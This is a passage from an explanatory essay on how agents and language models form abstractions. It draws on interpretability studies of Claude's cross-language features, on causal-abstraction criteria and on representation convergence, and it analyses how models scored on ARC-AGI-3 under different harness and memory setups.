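Sutton argued that designers should build in methods for discovering structure and leave the discoveries to the machine. He did not argue that agents should react to raw signals. A latent state that a network learns from video is compatible with his argument, unlike a hand-written list of object types.

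The trade-off between approximation and sample error may explain why built-in categories help early and hurt later. A designer's categories reduce how much the agent has to learn from data. But if the designer left out a distinction that matters, no amount of data will restore it, just as more tastes could not correct the pooled estimate in the berry calculation. Sutton's history concerns the long run, in which data and computing power kept growing. An animal with a short life, or a robot with 62 hours of recordings, may never have enough data for built-in categories to become a handicap.

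In practice, every system has some abstraction built in. Even AlphaZero started from the ready-made board that Konidaris pointed out, though the chess program looks like a clear case of Sutton's lesson.

| System | What the designers supplied | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom foragers | Five separate features and the correct actions during training | Which features matter |
| AlphaZero | The board as a grid of known pieces, and the legal moves | Which positions and moves are good |
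| Gated autoencoder | The number of components to select | Which components are predictable |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | The arm's position, the goal pictures and the intermediate goals | A latent state for images, and how actions change it |

Learned states in one part of a system may therefore outperform designed ones only when another part is well designed. V-JEPA 2-AC would probably do much worse at placing cups if it had to work out the intermediate goals itself, since Assran and colleagues say that planning over many steps remains difficult.

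Designers can also supply examples of what should count as the same, without defining the category. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that pushes a cube. The robot should act the same way when the lights dim, but it may need information about the light for something else. SplitJEPA therefore divides its latent state into a part that stays the same across such changes and a part that varies, and keeps both.

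An encoder can keep all the information and still fail to produce this division. Suppose the cube's position is 2 and the brightness is first 1 and then 2. A good code would be (2, 1) and (2, 2). Another encoder might add the square of the brightness to the position, giving (3, 1) and (6, 2). This code loses nothing, since subtracting the square of the second number from the first gives the position. But a controller that reads only the first number would respond as if the cube had moved.

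Hua and colleagues prove that, under certain statistical assumptions, learning to predict the next latent state rules out curved mixtures like this one. It can leave position and brightness mixed by a rotation, however. To remove the rotation, they train the encoder on pairs of observations that share the cube's position but differ in other ways, and require the first part of the state to match within each pair. Their experiments with simulated systems and robot manipulation support the theory.

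The method works only if the pairs vary enough. If the camera always moves left when the lights dim, some combination of viewpoint and brightness never changes within a pair. The encoder can't distinguish that combination from a property of the cube, and may put it in the part of the state meant to stay the same. If the lights later dim while the camera stays still, the robot may act as if the cube had moved.

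## Abstraction in large deployed models

The training pairs in SplitJEPA specify which differences a robot should ignore. The makers of large language models give much less guidance. They first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Later training rewards useful answers, but neither stage specifies a list of categories. If the results with small networks carry over, the model should form variables shared across languages, because the next word in millions of texts depends on the same facts about the world. It could in principle learn about berries separately in every language instead.

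### Features shared across languages and pictures

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for shared variables in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Single units in such a model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity of one middle layer from millions of "features", only a few of which could be active at once. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity, in line with the linear representation hypothesis.

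One feature became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese or Russian. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the team held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature influences what the model writes. But the feature never reaches that value in ordinary use, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what it does there.

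*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, reports a more specific test, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Some active features were specific to one language, while others, such as those for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three. The team then suppressed the features for "opposite" and put in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" worked in the same way. These features meet the definition of a concept better than anything in the worm or the bacterium, since the model can combine one feature with different operations and express the result in different languages.

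*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an exact criterion for whether a network uses a category. A researcher proposes a simple program and a translation from states of the network to states of the program. The program is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating its state always gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the program.

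One of their examples involves "same" and "different", the relations that bees learned to follow. The program takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and works in three steps.

1. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, and 0 otherwise.
2. B₂ is 1 if the last two match, and 0 otherwise.
3. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

In the network, two hidden units receive the first pair of inputs. Their activities are

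h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

h₁ and h₂ are equal exactly when x₁ and x₂ match, so the two units together represent "the first pair match", though neither does alone. For the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair match and the second don't, so the answer is "no". A researcher can then run the network on an input whose first pair is 0, 1 and copy the resulting values of h₁ and h₂ into the original run. In the program, neither pair would now match, so the answer should switch to "yes". The network's answer does switch, and it also agrees with the program after every other such swap.

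Such a swap shows that later layers use the information, which a decoder can't show. Swapping "opposite" for "synonym" is a rougher version of Geiger and colleagues' test, on a model with far too many parts to try every swap.

The criterion also depends on which translations a researcher allows. A circuit might store only the final answer and whether the first pair match. Those two values determine whether the second pair match, so a loose enough translation would let a researcher describe the circuit as comparing both pairs. Geiger and colleagues therefore warn that loose translation rules can justify too many claims about what a system represents.

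Shared features may partly explain why large models succeed. A model that uses the same features for several languages can apply in French what it learned from English text. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. But larger models also have more capacity and usually more training, so we can't separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of size using this correlation.

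### Compression in models and in people

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) compared the categories in language models with those of people. Their human data, from classic experiments of the 1970s, cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, with ratings of how typical each item is. For the models, they took the internal code for each item's name and grouped the codes with k-means, a method that finds clusters with little spread.

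They scored each set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + βD.

I(X; C) is the information that the category carries about the item, and it is small when there are few, broad categories. D is the average squared distance between an item's code and the centre of its category, and β sets how much this loss of detail counts. A lower L means a better compromise between having few, broad categories and keeping detail.

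Suppose the codes for eight berries form two clusters of four. The average squared distance from a code to the centre of its own cluster is 0.2, and the average to the centre of all eight is 1.5. With β = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Categories | I(X; C) | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category for all eight | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two categories of four | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Eight separate berries | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |

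The models' clusters matched human categories well above chance. The models did much worse at reproducing typicality judgments, such as people's view that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Their clusters also had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep detail that is inefficient by this measure but useful in varied situations.

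The models' better compression is less surprising than it sounds, because K-means chooses clusters to make D small, while people sort birds and furniture for other reasons. L also depends on the scale of the distances. If every distance in the berry example were four times as long, D would be sixteen times as large, and keeping all eight berries separate would have the best score.

The comparison counts against a simple link between human-like categories and ability. BERT, a small model from 2018, matched the human categories better than some much larger and far more capable later models. The models of 2025 also compressed more tightly than people, yet people were still well ahead of them at some tasks, which suggests that the tightest compression is not the best.

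### Whether separate models converge

If the world favours certain categories, models trained separately should grow to resemble one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening, even between models of text and models of images. One reason they give is that the more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations can serve them all, which is similar to the result about numbers of tasks.

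Their main measure compares neighbours in a collection of captioned pictures. For each picture, they find the ten others that an image model encodes most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model encodes most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Better language models scored higher with image models, but the highest score was about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With about a thousand pairs, chance would give 0.01. The models therefore agree much more than unrelated ones would, but their representations are still far from the same.

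In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić reply that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling which items belong together and measuring how much similarity was left. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

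This smaller claim is still interesting, because an agent that has to guess about a new berry mainly needs to know which familiar berries are most like it. But the size of the collection also matters. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a robin may be any small bird, whereas among millions it may be another robin in the same pose. Two models could agree on the nearest neighbour in the small collection and disagree in the large one. Agreement also doesn't make a category correct, since models that learned from much the same web pages could have learned the same shortcuts.

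### Games without instructions

Models could learn the categories discussed so far from years of human text. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 unfamiliar games that test whether a model can form suitable categories for something new. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

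The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some things pursue goals. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If it could, the two games probably had too much in common. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished.

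The score for a level rewards economy as well as success. If a typical successful human needs h actions and the model needs a, the model scores

(h/a)²,

with a cap for models that are faster than people. Twice as many actions as the human gives 25 per cent, and ten times as many gives 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished just that level at human speed would score 6.7 per cent on the game.

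When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. A model could get about 0.44 per cent by finishing the first of five levels in one of 15 games at human speed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded attempts and found three common failures.

- The models noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game about painting, Opus had seen by its sixth action that one key turned a container and another poured paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to turn the container and then dip it.
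- They used the wrong level of abstraction, treating a new game as a familiar one such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. They then spent their actions testing rules that belonged to the other game.
- They finished a level without understanding it. In one game Opus believed that a click teleported its character. This was false, but it still finished the first level in 37 actions. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and the false theory got in the way until the end.

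A model that mistakes a new game for Breakout has grouped its input incorrectly, like a bird that treats anything red and round as an edible berry. The organisers describe Opus as compressing its observations into a confident but false theory, while GPT-5.5 named the right idea more often but had trouble settling on it. In a game built on mirror images, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirroring, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

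The analysis has some limits. AI programs reviewed the recordings first, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs designed to elicit explanations, because the scored runs did not include it. The contrast between the two models also can't explain their ranking, since both scores are close to zero.

### How the scores rose

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores in two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories to make room.

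| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores differ by 37 points, but at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same level, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the standard setup by 34 points. Effort made a large difference only in the standard setup, perhaps because the model had to work out its earlier conclusions again.

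At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up. By this measure, the model learned the games from less experience than people did, which is the kind of advantage grouping should give.

Later models have done about as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and GPT-6.2 at 100, all in November. Their scores still depend on the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100 per cent with an adapter and scored 70.3 in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 with an adapter and 49.8 in the standard setup. The ranking of the two leading models therefore depends on how much information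 the software around them stores.

### From notes to causes

Astra's notes seem to show abstraction. In one game it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that its character was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. A full picture of the grid takes up to 16,384 bits, since each of the 4,096 cells can have any of 16 colours. The note takes about 15 bits, with twelve for the position, one for whether the character is carrying something and two for the direction. In another game, Astra described moving parts by colour and length, and wrote its plans as a sequence of changes to those lengths. ARC Prize calls the result a compact symbolic world model and treats it as a key part of how Astra played.

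Describing the games in terms of objects and rules was clearly not enough for Astra to win, since earlier models had done something similar with much less success. ARC Prize wrote that Claude Opus 4.8 read the games as "objects & systems, not pictures", in a post reproduced in Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but that model scored 1.5 per cent. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent, translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Better descriptions went with better scores, and ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise than those of other models, but each new model also improved in other ways.

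Comparing the two setups is cleaner because both use the same model. Astra could form the same abstractions in either, yet its score changed a great deal. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest parts of the conversation once it grew long. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, according to Noqta. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves such settings out of the official setup so that it can compare companies' models fairly.

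OpenAI's test included the painting game in which Opus 4.7 had failed to combine turning and dipping. No leading model had got past the game's first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with its reasoning preserved. A failure that looks like a missing concept can therefore come partly from forgetting, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7 are different models.

So abstraction was not the only limit. But the gain from memory doesn't show that abstraction was unimportant, because much of what the memory held was abstract. Noqta describes a model that still had a record of moving a purple block, but had lost the hypothesis that made the move worth trying. The record is close to raw signal, while the hypothesis groups that move with many other possible moves. Summarising old material is also a form of abstraction, since it keeps what matters and drops the rest.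 The adapter may have helped by letting Astra keep abstractions it had already formed, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this because the preserved reasoning is hidden.

A more direct test would make the same model use more abstraction. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a harness called Schema. A harness is the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions. Schema makes the model decide which objects and properties to track, write the game's rules as a program, and test the program against everything that has happened so far. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33 per cent without it.

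That is a large gain with no change to the model's weights. But Schema also gives the model a full history, a way to run code and a check on its predictions, and any of these could help without the objects and rules. Zeng and colleagues reran the model with more effort on every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones.

Results from PRO-LONG, another harness, suggest that a model doesn't need to be told to write down objects and rules. PRO-LONG stores the whole history in an external log and lets the model retrieve the parts it needs. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema while using roughly a fifth as many tokens. A model apparently makes its own abstractions when it has the history and the tools. When Astra played a maze game with PRO-LONG, it wrote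 one program for finding a route, others for combat and for the movements of patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, also attributes an agent's success to many choices about design and training, including ways to fit a large model onto one graphics processor. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, in a competition that ran on limited hardware. It recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files, and it learned about each new game only through these files and its current context.

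A hand-made abstraction can also be too narrow. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a harness that researchers had developed using three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0 on another.

Researchers could test the role of the notes by changing them during play, similar to Geiger and colleagues' swaps. If they replaced a true rule with a false one, a model that relied on the rule should start to make the mistakes that would follow from the false rule. They could also replace all the rules with a plain record of frames and actions, while keeping the model's reasoning time the same and removing any hidden copy of the rules. The drop in performance would then measure how much it helps to have the rules ready. The drop would be small for a model that quickly worked out the rules again from the record,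 even if it could not play without them.

The games also favour abstraction. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a short set of rules describes each one completely. The designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts, so a model is unlikely to succeed by luck. A model that finds the short description has nearly solved the game. This is good evidence for the conditional claim about grouping, but weaker evidence about settings where no short description exists.

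### Misread pictures

ARC-AGI-3 also makes perception easy. A model receives the colour of every cell as a number, so, like AlphaZero, which is given the board position, it does not have to separate the objects in a photograph. The ARC Prize Foundation took the 97.1 per cent result as evidence that difficulty perceiving the grid was not holding models back.

A model that works from a photograph has to find the objects first, and it may misidentify them. By the data-processing inequality, once the image encoder has lost a detail, later reasoning cannrecover it from the encoding. The model can sometimes infer the missing detail from its training. For example, a model trained on millions of pictures of dogs can infer that a blurred dog has four legs. If the dog has three, that inference is wrong, and a stronger concept of "dog" could make the model more confident in it.
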